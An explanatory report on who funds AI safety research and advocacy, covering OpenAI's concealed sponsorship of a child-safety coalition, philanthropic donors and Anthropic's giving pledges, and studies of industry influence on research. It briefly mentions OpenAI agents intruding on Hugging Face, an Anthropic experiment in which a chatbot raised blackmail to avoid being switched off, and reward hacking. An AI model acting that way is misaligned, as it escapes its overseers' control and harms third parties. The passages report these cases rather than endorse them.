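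Many child-safety groups disliked the Act. After Common Sense Media met some of them in February, the sponsors put the ballot measure on hold and negotiated with the state legislature instead, according to Wikiwand's copy of the Wikipedia article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. In March the coalition asked groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, which the Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial". The coalition's homepage and member list still did not name OpenAI.

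At least two groups withdrew when they learned who was paying. One nonprofit leader told the Standard anonymously that it was "a very grimy feeling" and that the emails had been misleading. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned who was paying before he joined, and declined. Gizmodo asked OpenAI about its role but had received no answer by publication.

OpenAI disclosed its role in some places. It had publicly announced its support for the Act, and in January it filed a required disclosure form with California's election authorities. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026) gives the committee's registered name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone who looked up the committee could have found this, but few people would, and the campaign left OpenAI's name out of the emails and web pages that people would read.

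The omission mattered because OpenAI had a large stake in the details. EPIC (2026) joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, arguing that its protections for children were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT. A child-safety group might still have supported the policy priorities, which were separate from the ballot measure, but it would have had good reason to read them more carefully.

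*Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*, an article by Wilkins, describes how a coalition funded by OpenAI asked child-safety advocates for endorsements. The case is good evidence that an AI company concealed its sponsorship of a campaign, but it is not evidence about research. Nothing in the article suggests that OpenAI paid for the advocates' own work or that any of them had produced a study for it. The headline seems to be why many people now believe that OpenAI secretly funded research groups.

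The coalition fits the usual definition of a front group, an organisation that appears independent but was set up or controlled by the interest it speaks for. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. Viewers would naturally have assumed that the coalition already existed and OpenAI had agreed to help it.

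## Philanthropic money behind warnings about AI

A small group of wealthy donors pays for much of the research and publicity about catastrophic risk from AI. Some of them invested early in AI companies, and Anthropic's founders and staff may soon have far more to give than any of these donors. The donors publish more about their grants than most campaign groups do, but many of the totals people cite come from websites that collected them second-hand, and some are wrong.

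### The main funders

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its staff recommend grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In an account for Stanford PACS, a Stanford University centre on philanthropy, Tuna said the couple chose not to hire their own foundation staff because they wanted to build something that other donors could use.

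Donors other than Good Ventures have begun to give through Coefficient. They provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, according to its chief executive, Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. In September, Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. These totals also cover global health and farm animal welfare, so they are much larger than Coefficient's spending on AI.

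A widely repeated figure for AI alone is $336 million. The online article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives this figure both for Coefficient's funding of AI safety research since 2017 and for everything Coefficient has distributed since 2011. The second claim must be wrong, because Coefficient directed about three times as much in 2025 alone. The first is more plausible, but the article is not a reliable source for either because it confuses the two.

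Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's misbehaving agents, is among the largest known recipients. Smith reported that Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025. Stan's later article draws on the same interview with Berger, so it does not independently confirm the figure. Open Philanthropy's own grant pages record older funding for Redwood, with four grants totalling $9.42 million on one page and a further $10.7 million over 18 months on another.

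*Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites tax filings showing that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop may only reflect bookkeeping rather than the loss of a donor, because US nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it. The later $36 million grant is about 12 times the $2.9 million Redwood spent in 2024, so one funder's decision largely determined how big Redwood could become.

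Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute's biggest gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave it cryptocurrency tokens worth about $665 million at the time, though their value depended on when the institute could sell them.

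The OpenAI Foundation is potentially much richer than any of these, but has only recently begun to give on a large scale. It granted $7.6 million in 2024 (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the following year, after an earlier commitment of $25 billion with no time frame. The $1 billion is for health research, AI's effects on jobs and mental health, and a programme on the dangers of more capable AI, so only part of it could pay for work on catastrophic risk.

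Coefficient also supports MATS Research, which trains people to do AI safety research. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* reproduces the text of a $23.6 million grant but marks the entry as having failed a source check.

| Funder and recipient | Amount | Purpose | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: all recipients | Over $1 billion in 2025 | All causes | Coefficient's own letter |
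| Coefficient Giving: Redwood Research | $36 million, November 2025 | AI safety research | Smith's article |
| Open Philanthropy: Redwood Research | $20.1 million in earlier grants | General support | The funder's grant pages |
| Open Philanthropy: MATS Research | $23.6 million over two years, May 2025 | Training researchers | An aggregator's copy, which failed its own check |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund: all recipients | $150 million since 2019 | No breakdown | *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, unconfirmed |
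| OpenAI Foundation: all recipients | $7.6 million in 2024 | All causes | Tax filing, reported by Beaty |
| OpenAI Foundation: all recipients | $1 billion pledged in March 2026 | Health, jobs, mental health and AI risks | The foundation's announcement |

A fairer comparison for these sums than an AI company's whole research budget, most of which goes on building products, is the Alignment Project, a British fund for outside research on AI safety that OpenAI and other companies support. Its £27 million is close to the value of Coefficient's $36 million grant, which also pays for outside safety research. But the Alignment Project divided its money among 60 projects, and OpenAI provided only about a fifth of it.

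### Ties to AI companies

Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was once a non-voting observer on its board. In early 2025 they moved their shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. The transfer removes the most obvious personal motive for favouring Anthropic. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more money to give away when Anthropic does well, and outsiders cannot see who receives that money.

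Coefficient also has a family tie to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that this job had influenced Coefficient's grants.

The relationship predates Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its grant page disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario. At the time, Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

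Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in May 2021 and has been an observer on its board. This gives the Future of Life Institute an indirect tie to Anthropic, though Buterin's gift makes the institute less dependent on AI wealth. Elon Musk gave $10 million for the institute's research grants in 2015, eight years before he founded the AI company xAI.

The OpenAI Foundation has the closest tie to an AI company, because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI and its board controls the company. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's programme on risks from more capable AI. The foundation's head of health grants, Jacob Trefethen, came from Coefficient, a funder with shared interests.

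The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* compares this arrangement with the way nonprofit health insurers in California became businesses in the 1990s. Those conversions created separately governed foundations, whose boards could fund research that damaged the insurers without also having to answer for the insurers' business. The OpenAI Foundation's board is responsible for both the foundation's grants and OpenAI's business.

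### What the Anthropic listing changed

In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that all seven Anthropic co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each held about 240 million shares when the company filed to go public. When Anthropic listed in November at $83 a share, 80% of their combined holdings was worth about $112 billion.

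The listing gave the pledge a market value but did not make it binding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when. They also face restrictions on selling their shares for up to a year. By 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the listing price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, December 2026), which would put the pledge at roughly $163 billion.

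Anthropic's employees can give sooner, though many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. About half take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches each share they donate with up to three more. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the match is a cost to Anthropic's other shareholders.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. The fund may support nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people. Anthropic has not announced when the fund will start.

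Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that the employees' pledges, the match and the fund were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. The employees' own shares made up only $23 billion of this. The other $133 billion, about 85%, is company money, although people may well describe the whole total as donations from idealistic staff. The founders' pledge is separate and counts as owners' money.

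Anthropic's founders will not lose control of the company by giving away shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company the founders jointly own holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a founder can keep a say in how those votes are used after giving away 98% of their stake. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint most of the board. A founder who keeps the pledge will have a much smaller financial stake in Anthropic, but a research group that accepts the founder's donation will still be taking money from someone who helps run the company.

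### Where $40 billion a year comes from

People often say this new wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American giving. The number comes from a rough calculation in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), published in May, before Anthropic went public.

| Source | Ransohoff's calculation | Charitable assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | About $220 billion |
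| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their 13% share of a company worth $900 billion | About $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | A deliberately cautious estimate, including the match | About $60 billion |
| Total | | About $370 billion |

Ransohoff then assumed that the donors would spend 10% of their assets each year, or $37 billion. Berger rounds the assets up to $400 billion and gets about $40 billion a year. If the companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15% a year, annual spending would be around $100 billion.

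The estimate depends heavily on the assumed spending rate. US private foundations must normally pay out 5% a year, and at that rate $370 billion would yield $18.5 billion a year. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who debated the estimate with Berger, said wealthy people have tended to give only about 1% or 1.5% a year, according to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. At 1.5%, the total would be less than $6 billion a year. That rate is probably too low for money already in a foundation, but it may be realistic for founders who can still change their minds.

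Employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for paying out the money. Berger said these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replied that an average doesn't show that some accounts pay out nothing.

Anthropic's listing has since raised some of the figures in Ransohoff's calculation. The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, $22 billion more than she assumed, and the Public Benefit Fund added about $70 billion that she had not counted. With her other figures unchanged, 10% a year would now be about $46 billion. The donors also care about global health, animal welfare and poverty, so these totals are not a forecast of spending on AI safety. But AI safety is a small field, and even 1% of her original $37 billion would be $370 million a year, more than *Who Funds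 the Watchdogs* attributes to Coefficient's AI safety research grants over about nine years.

### From grants to the public

Research institutes are the most traditional way for grants to influence public debate. They publish findings that reporters and officials use, and AI companies sometimes ask them for help. OpenAI, for example, called in Redwood and one other outside group after its agents intruded on Hugging Face. Berger told Smith that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. He also said that people who gain technical experience at such institutes could later work for regulators.

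Donors have also paid for experts to work in government. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Fellows answer to the office they join, and few legislators could otherwise afford a specialist. But a donor who funds AI fellows rather than, say, housing experts affects which subjects a legislator's staff know well.

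Donors can influence journalism in a similar way. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose donors have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, pays for reporters to work in newsrooms. Even when editors keep full control of these reporters' stories, a newsroom can run more stories about AI than it would have paid for itself. The center also publishes Transformer, the outlet that criticised Public First Action, so safety donors have paid for at least some criticism of their own side.

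The newest route is online video. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described an event in Berkeley, California, where video creators got advice on explaining how AI could wipe out humankind. The event ended the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, including some who had covered climate change or romance novels. During the fellowship, 60% of their content had to concern AI's effects on society. Videos about job losses counted, so the rule gave the organisers more control over the creators' subject than over their conclusions.

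ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, sponsors videos by established creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

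Not all of these creators share their sponsors' views. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, said that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us" but wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions. Build American AI's campaign gave influencers scripts, but the Inquirer does not report that these creators received any. Its account names the groups that sponsored videos but does not trace each group's money to its donors, so it does not show that Moskovitz or Tallinn paid for any particular video.

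Creators also have a strong incentive, even without a sponsor, to make findings sound frightening, because YouTube rewards them for attracting viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the Berkeley audience about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot had raised the idea of blackmail as a way to stay switched on. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views, but a viewer who saw only the title would have had a very poor idea of the main result.

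### Who chooses, who publishes and what donors disclose

Coefficient's staff choose which applicants to recommend to donors, much as OpenAI's staff choose projects for its research on teenagers. Because Coefficient is so large, researchers it turns down may struggle to find another funder. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety start-up, who described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He is not neutral, because Coefficient had declined his request for $1 million, but successful applicants have little reason to complain.

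Industrial selection can happen even when donors, rather than companies, choose which researchers to fund. A donor who thinks AI could kill everyone will naturally fund researchers who take that possibility seriously, giving them an advantage over equally able researchers who think the danger is remote. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several people to evaluate applicants separately, which reduces this problem a little but does not remove it if most of the evaluators share the donor's worries.

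The grant terms appear to leave recipients free to publish. Both of Open Philanthropy's grant pages for Redwood describe the money as general support, which Redwood could spend as it liked, unlike a contract for one study. There is no sign that Coefficient can block its grantees' papers. The grant pages themselves warrant a little more caution, because Redwood's staff reviewed one of them before Open Philanthropy published it. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it gave Redwood some influence over how its funder described it.

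Funders vary in how much they disclose. Open Philanthropy published individual grants with their amounts and purposes, while OpenAI gave only a combined total for its 14 policy grants. Outsiders cannot look up the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares. Employees' giving may be even harder to follow. When someone gives through a donor-advised fund, the recipient's public records need not name the donor, so a safety group could receive a good deal of Anthropic wealth without readers of its reports knowing. METR avoids this problem by refusing donations from employees of leading AI companies, though the rule would be expensive for groups with fewer other donors.

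### The critics and the donors' reply

The most hostile account is the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (September 2026). It describes a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, philanthropies pay journalists to cover them, and public fear then gives the evaluators more power. It also objects that investors in AI companies fund the groups that assess those companies. This is true of Tallinn, and the objection deserves an answer from anyone who would criticise the same arrangement at a drug company.

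Much of the rest is about politics. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the "censorship industry" and presents AI safety as that industry's successor. Its evidence includes one researcher's 2021 proposals for limiting Donald Trump's posts on Facebook, and the fact that METR's chief executive supports open borders. Neither is relevant to who funds a safety test or whether the result is correct. The foundation also complains that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the US government. If anything, that money makes RAND less dependent on people with shares in AI companies.

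*Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes a more careful argument about SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on safety. Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on the scoring method. Anthropic consistently ranks first. It may deserve to, and SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5. But a reader comparing Anthropic with its competitors would want to know about both ties. SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest.

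Some criticism comes from people who share the donors' concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, told the Inquirer that many AI safety advocates risked being "too cozy" with AI companies. He thought this could make them reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt the companies badly. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, instead said that large sums going to the opposing camps had polarised the debate at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Her criticism applies to Leading the Future's donors as much as to Moskovitz.

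Reich's objection applies even to excellent grants. He argues that large-scale philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence, so a democracy should scrutinise it like any other power. Berger replies that governments and markets neglect some important problems, and donors can fund work on them before most voters are interested. AI safety was one such problem ten years ago, when many people found Coefficient's concern about it strange. Both arguments seem right, and neither depends on whether the donor owns shares in Anthropic.

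Defenders of the safety donors point out that the donors and their grantees often criticise the companies. When Anthropic went public, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. An investor interested only in the share price would be unlikely to say that in the week of the listing. His statement is weaker evidence about grantees, who may find it easier to criticise the whole industry than to single out the company their funder helped to start.

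Both donors were also worried about AI before Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its shares cannot explain why they began to worry. Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk by 2017, and Tallinn co-founded a Cambridge research centre on threats to human survival in 2012. The shares might still affect which safety groups the donors fund now, or how hard those groups are on Anthropic. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an Anthropic employee's fear of advanced AI came before their shares. Some joined because they already had that fear, while others may have developed it after they started work and received shares.

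## Whether funding changes what the research says

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing conclusions about AI safety by who funded the research, whether an AI company or a philanthropy worried about catastrophic risk. Researchers have measured how many papers have authors with company ties, which topics those authors choose and how much attention their papers get. A computer can count affiliations and citations, but someone usually has to read a paper carefully to judge what it concludes.

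### Company ties in social media research

The closest evidence concerns social media. In January 2026 Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 research articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for authors who had received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked for one of them, or collaborated with their staff. They counted one of these ties as disclosable if it was recent enough that the journal's rules required authors to declare it.

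The team found disclosable ties for 49% of the articles, but a reader could have spotted a company link in only 20%. The difference is the "nearly one-third" in news headlines. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit their social media papers and correct the record, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026).

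These figures count other ties to companies as well as funding. The most common tie was collaboration, so an article about Twitter would count if one of its authors had recently written a paper with someone at Google. That author has much less reason to please a sponsor than someone who depends on a grant.

However, public records miss most grants. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the records with the CVs of academics who had edited the articles. Published acknowledgements and company announcements revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor, with a plausible range of 5% to 25%. The study's share of articles with ties can't be scaled up by the same factor, because the 14% covers only funding, it comes from a small group of editors, and many of the missed grants may have gone to people the study had already counted. But some of the articles the study treated as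 independent probably had ties to company funding.

Articles with ties received about twice as much attention as the others. Researchers cited them more, and they appeared more often in policy documents, news stories, social media posts and Wikipedia articles.

Company ties also varied by topic. They were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which included many experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm caused by the platforms. In their earlier paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues noted that Google, Facebook and Twitter had all funded or helped with research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false stories. This fits the pattern of distraction research, but a company might also fund such work because labels are easy to add to its product.

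The misinformation articles received, on average, half as many citations as those on platform dynamics. But there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics received similar total citations, and the misinformation articles drew more public engagement overall. If company money shaped the debate, it may have done so by increasing the number of articles on a topic rather than each one's influence.

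### Did the companies choose famous scientists?

Companies may simply support researchers who are already prominent. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a disclosable tie, compared with 21% of all 1,210 authors. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of company support, which the study measured in years of funding or collaboration, not dollars. Because so few authors had ties, even an equal split among them would have given the top tenth nearly half of the support.

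Prominence could explain much of the extra attention, because well-known scientists attract both citations and company ties. Company data may also have helped these scientists become well known, or people who publish more may have more chances to form ties with companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which came first. Prominence explains the difference in topics less convincingly, unless the best-known researchers happened to prefer studying misinformation.

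Prominent scientists also judge other people's work. About a third of the 80 academic editors had a disclosable tie, and none of the published articles mentioned it. Of the articles handled by editors with ties, 11% were by the editor's own recent co-authors. The study found no such case among editors without ties. Industrial selection can therefore affect researchers who never took company money, through the editors who handle their papers.

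Meta, Google and Microsoft also build AI, and social media researchers depend on company data much as AI safety researchers depend on access to models. But the study didn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic, and philanthropies pay for a much larger part of AI safety research. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences and online, not in these journals. Even for social media, the study didn't compare the articles' conclusions, so it can't show whether authors with ties were more favorable to the companies.

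### Citations at AI conferences

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* tracks acknowledged funding rather than general ties to companies. It covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, but not NeurIPS, which was missing from the database. Of the company-funded papers, 12% had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

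This comparison exaggerates the difference. The percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the group's papers have at least *h* citations each.

| Acknowledged funding | Papers | Median citations | h-index | h-index divided by papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
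| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed 893. The calculation also tends to produce lower percentages for larger groups. If every paper has ten citations, a group of ten papers and a group of a hundred both have an h-index of 10, but that is 100% of the smaller group and only 10% of the larger one.

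The median, or middle paper, gives a fairer comparison. The median company-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or nonprofit funding, which in turn received more than four times as many as the median paper with no acknowledged funding. Some of the advantage therefore probably comes from having any grant, or from being the sort of researcher who wins one. The study did not adjust for how prominent the authors already were, so companies may have picked people who would have done well anyway.

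Companies also fund useful tools, such as PyTorch, Meta's software library for building AI models, and researchers cite the tools they use. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023), which tracked how ideas spread between papers, found that the most influential work came from collaborations between companies and universities. This could be due to company publicity, but also to the combination of academic ideas with companies' computing power.

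The differences in topic were small. Company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to the ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another, but papers in the other two groups did so even more strongly, so the "greater insularity" in the study's full title is not well supported. The study did not separate AI safety from other subjects or record whether a paper's findings suited its sponsor.

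### Counting affiliations

Bosten and Kleinberg measured only researchers' exposure to companies. They found that more than a quarter of language technology papers since 2000 had a company-affiliated author. The share ranged from 18% at workshops to 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences. EMNLP's share may be higher because company papers are better, or because top conferences prefer the kind of work companies do. About nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had an author from outside industry, so many academics work with companies without holding a company job.

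Bosten and Kleinberg did not compare topics or findings, but they suggest a good test of the prominence explanation: comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. Even a clear change would not be conclusive, since people also change jobs because their interests have changed.

Other widely quoted counts also can't show whether funding changes conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla found that ten of 17 position papers (59%) on AI's ethical or social effects in *Science* and *Nature* had an author with a past or present tie to a large technology company. Later papers repeat the percentage without the count. The Tech Transparency Project identified 330 policy papers from 2005 to 2017 with some link to Google funding, and reported that the academics had not disclosed it in nearly two thirds of cases. The missing disclosures are worrying, but finding out whether the money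 affected the conclusions would require comparing these papers with similar ones by unfunded academics.

### Which risks companies study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers by staff at five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six US universities. It found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. Because the study compares employers, it shows what companies publish when they control the whole research agenda, but it can't show how company funding affects a professor's research.

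Safety research made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on making models behave as intended and testing them before release, while academics did far more of the influential work on bias.

The study also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas where AI is already in use or causing problems. The following rates are calculated from its counts, which split credit for each paper among the authors' institutions.

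| Area | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Factual and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these areas, which make up 4% of company papers. But the same areas make up only 6% of university papers, so academics neglect them too. Companies published much less than universities on medicine and misinformation, about as much on persuasion and addiction, and twice as much on errors. This is roughly what one would expect from commercial incentives, since customers notice errors and companies want to fix them.

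However, the counts are small, and only eight company papers were on misinformation. The keywords are also crude. A paper about using AI in hospitals counts under medicine even if it doesn't discuss danger, and only 26% of the medical papers were also safety papers. The behavioural category includes papers on "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success. These papers may not discuss chatbots that manipulate their users.

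*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* attributes the companies' priorities to commercial motives and a belief in existential risk, but does not test either explanation. A simpler explanation is that company staff can retrain and alter advanced models, which most academics can't, so they study questions that require this access. That would explain the emphasis on pre-release work, but not why companies with detailed usage records publish so little about what happens after release. Fear of lawsuits may better explain the lack of post-release research.

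Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. After accounting for topic, a company paper had roughly a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 1% or 2% for a university paper. This calculation doesn't account for the authors' reputations, which could again explain part of the gap.

Strauss and colleagues disclose funding from the Omidyar Network, which bought Anthropic shares in 2024. They also used an OpenAI model to help sort the papers. Their study is so critical of Anthropic and OpenAI that neither connection is a good reason to dismiss it, but both show how hard it is to find researchers with no ties to the industry.

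### Where researchers have compared findings

Findings are easier to compare when many studies ask the same question and measure the answer the same way, as has happened with some AI products in medicine. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 studies of software that looks for broken bones on X-rays. The manufacturers had funded six of the studies.

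In the funded studies the software found 94% of fractures, compared with 89% in the others. But it correctly cleared only 86% of X-rays without a fracture, compared with 90% in the others. If a hospital took 1,000 X-rays and 200 showed a fracture, the software would find 188 fractures and raise 112 false alarms at the funded studies' rates, and find 178 and raise 80 at the others' rates. Whether the funded studies make the software look better depends on whether the hospital worries more about missed fractures or time wasted on false alarms.

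Husarek and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. The two groups also covered different products. One of the unfunded studies tested a chest X-ray product that found only 42% of fractures, which could have lowered that group's result regardless of funding.

Reviews of other medical AI give weaker hints. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* reports that the most favourable claims about newer uses of stroke software often come from the manufacturers, while independent comparisons suggest that competing products perform similarly. For software that reads eye scans, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 38% of 131 studies were independent of the manufacturer, which may be too few for a good comparison with the rest.

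The measured effect of AI coding assistants appears to depend heavily on where a study takes place. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity and found a large effect in laboratory experiments but no clear effect in companies or open-source projects. It tested six possible reasons why results differed, but not funding. If companies mostly sponsored laboratory experiments, their studies would look more favourable even if everyone reported the results honestly.

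Some evidence also favours the companies. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) compared how fully papers at five AI conferences documented their methods. Academic papers were more complete until 2017, but since 2018 papers with company authors have generally been more complete. Careful documentation makes a result easier to check, but it doesn't show which studies a company chose not to run or publish.

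### What a study of AI safety would need

A study of AI safety would have to sort papers by funder and then compare their conclusions. Suppose that 80% of company-funded papers reach a favourable conclusion and 60% of independent ones do. This is close to the ratio Cochrane found for the conclusions of drug studies. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. The number of papers needed in each group is then approximately:

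(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term measures how much the results would vary by luck, and the last is the square of the difference. Reading about 158 papers in total is manageable, so the workload is not a good excuse for the lack of such a study.

The study would probably need more papers than this. If half of the supposedly independent papers had hidden company funding, that group's share of favourable conclusions would rise to 70%. The difference between the groups would shrink to ten percentage points, and the study would need about 290 papers per group. The 14% detection rate matters because a study with poor funding records could easily miss a real difference.

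A fair study would also separate papers into four groups, funded by companies, their owners, linked philanthropies and unconnected sources, because a philanthropy's grantees might exaggerate a danger that a company's grantees play down. Comparing every pair of groups takes six tests, each of which could give a false result. A standard correction for this raises the number of papers needed to about 122 per group, or 488 in total. Several papers from one laboratory would also provide less evidence than the same number from separate teams, since colleagues tend to share methods and opinions.

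The readers who judge the conclusions should not know who funded each paper. Someone else would have to remove the names, affiliations and acknowledgements. Readers might still recognise a well-known experiment, so they should also guess each paper's funder to test how well the blinding worked.

At least two people should read each paper, because judgments differ. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals*, readers who judged conclusions about cancer treatments reached a kappa of only 0.59. If readers of AI safety papers mislabelled one in ten, the number of papers needed in each group would rise from 79 to about 134.

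*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports agreement of 0.79 (kappa) in coding eight AI alignment papers, which suggests that consistent coding is possible. But the coding covered the papers' research practices, which are probably easier to judge than whom a conclusion favours.

Navaie also checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is very small and one person judged it, but the result suggests a serious obstacle to measuring the effect of funding. The best drug evidence comes from different sponsors testing the same medicines, whereas AI safety may have few cases in which a company and an outsider have tested the same model in the same way. Even OpenAI's and Epoch's results for o3 on FrontierMath came from different versions of the model and different sets of problems.

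Comparing funded teams with rejected applicants would remove much but not all of the difference in prominence. But one funder's list may be too short to detect an effect reliably. If each of the 101 teams that the UK's Alignment Project shortlisted wrote one paper, comparing the 60 winners with the other 41 would give a little under a 60% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60%. Several funders would need to pool their lists to do better.

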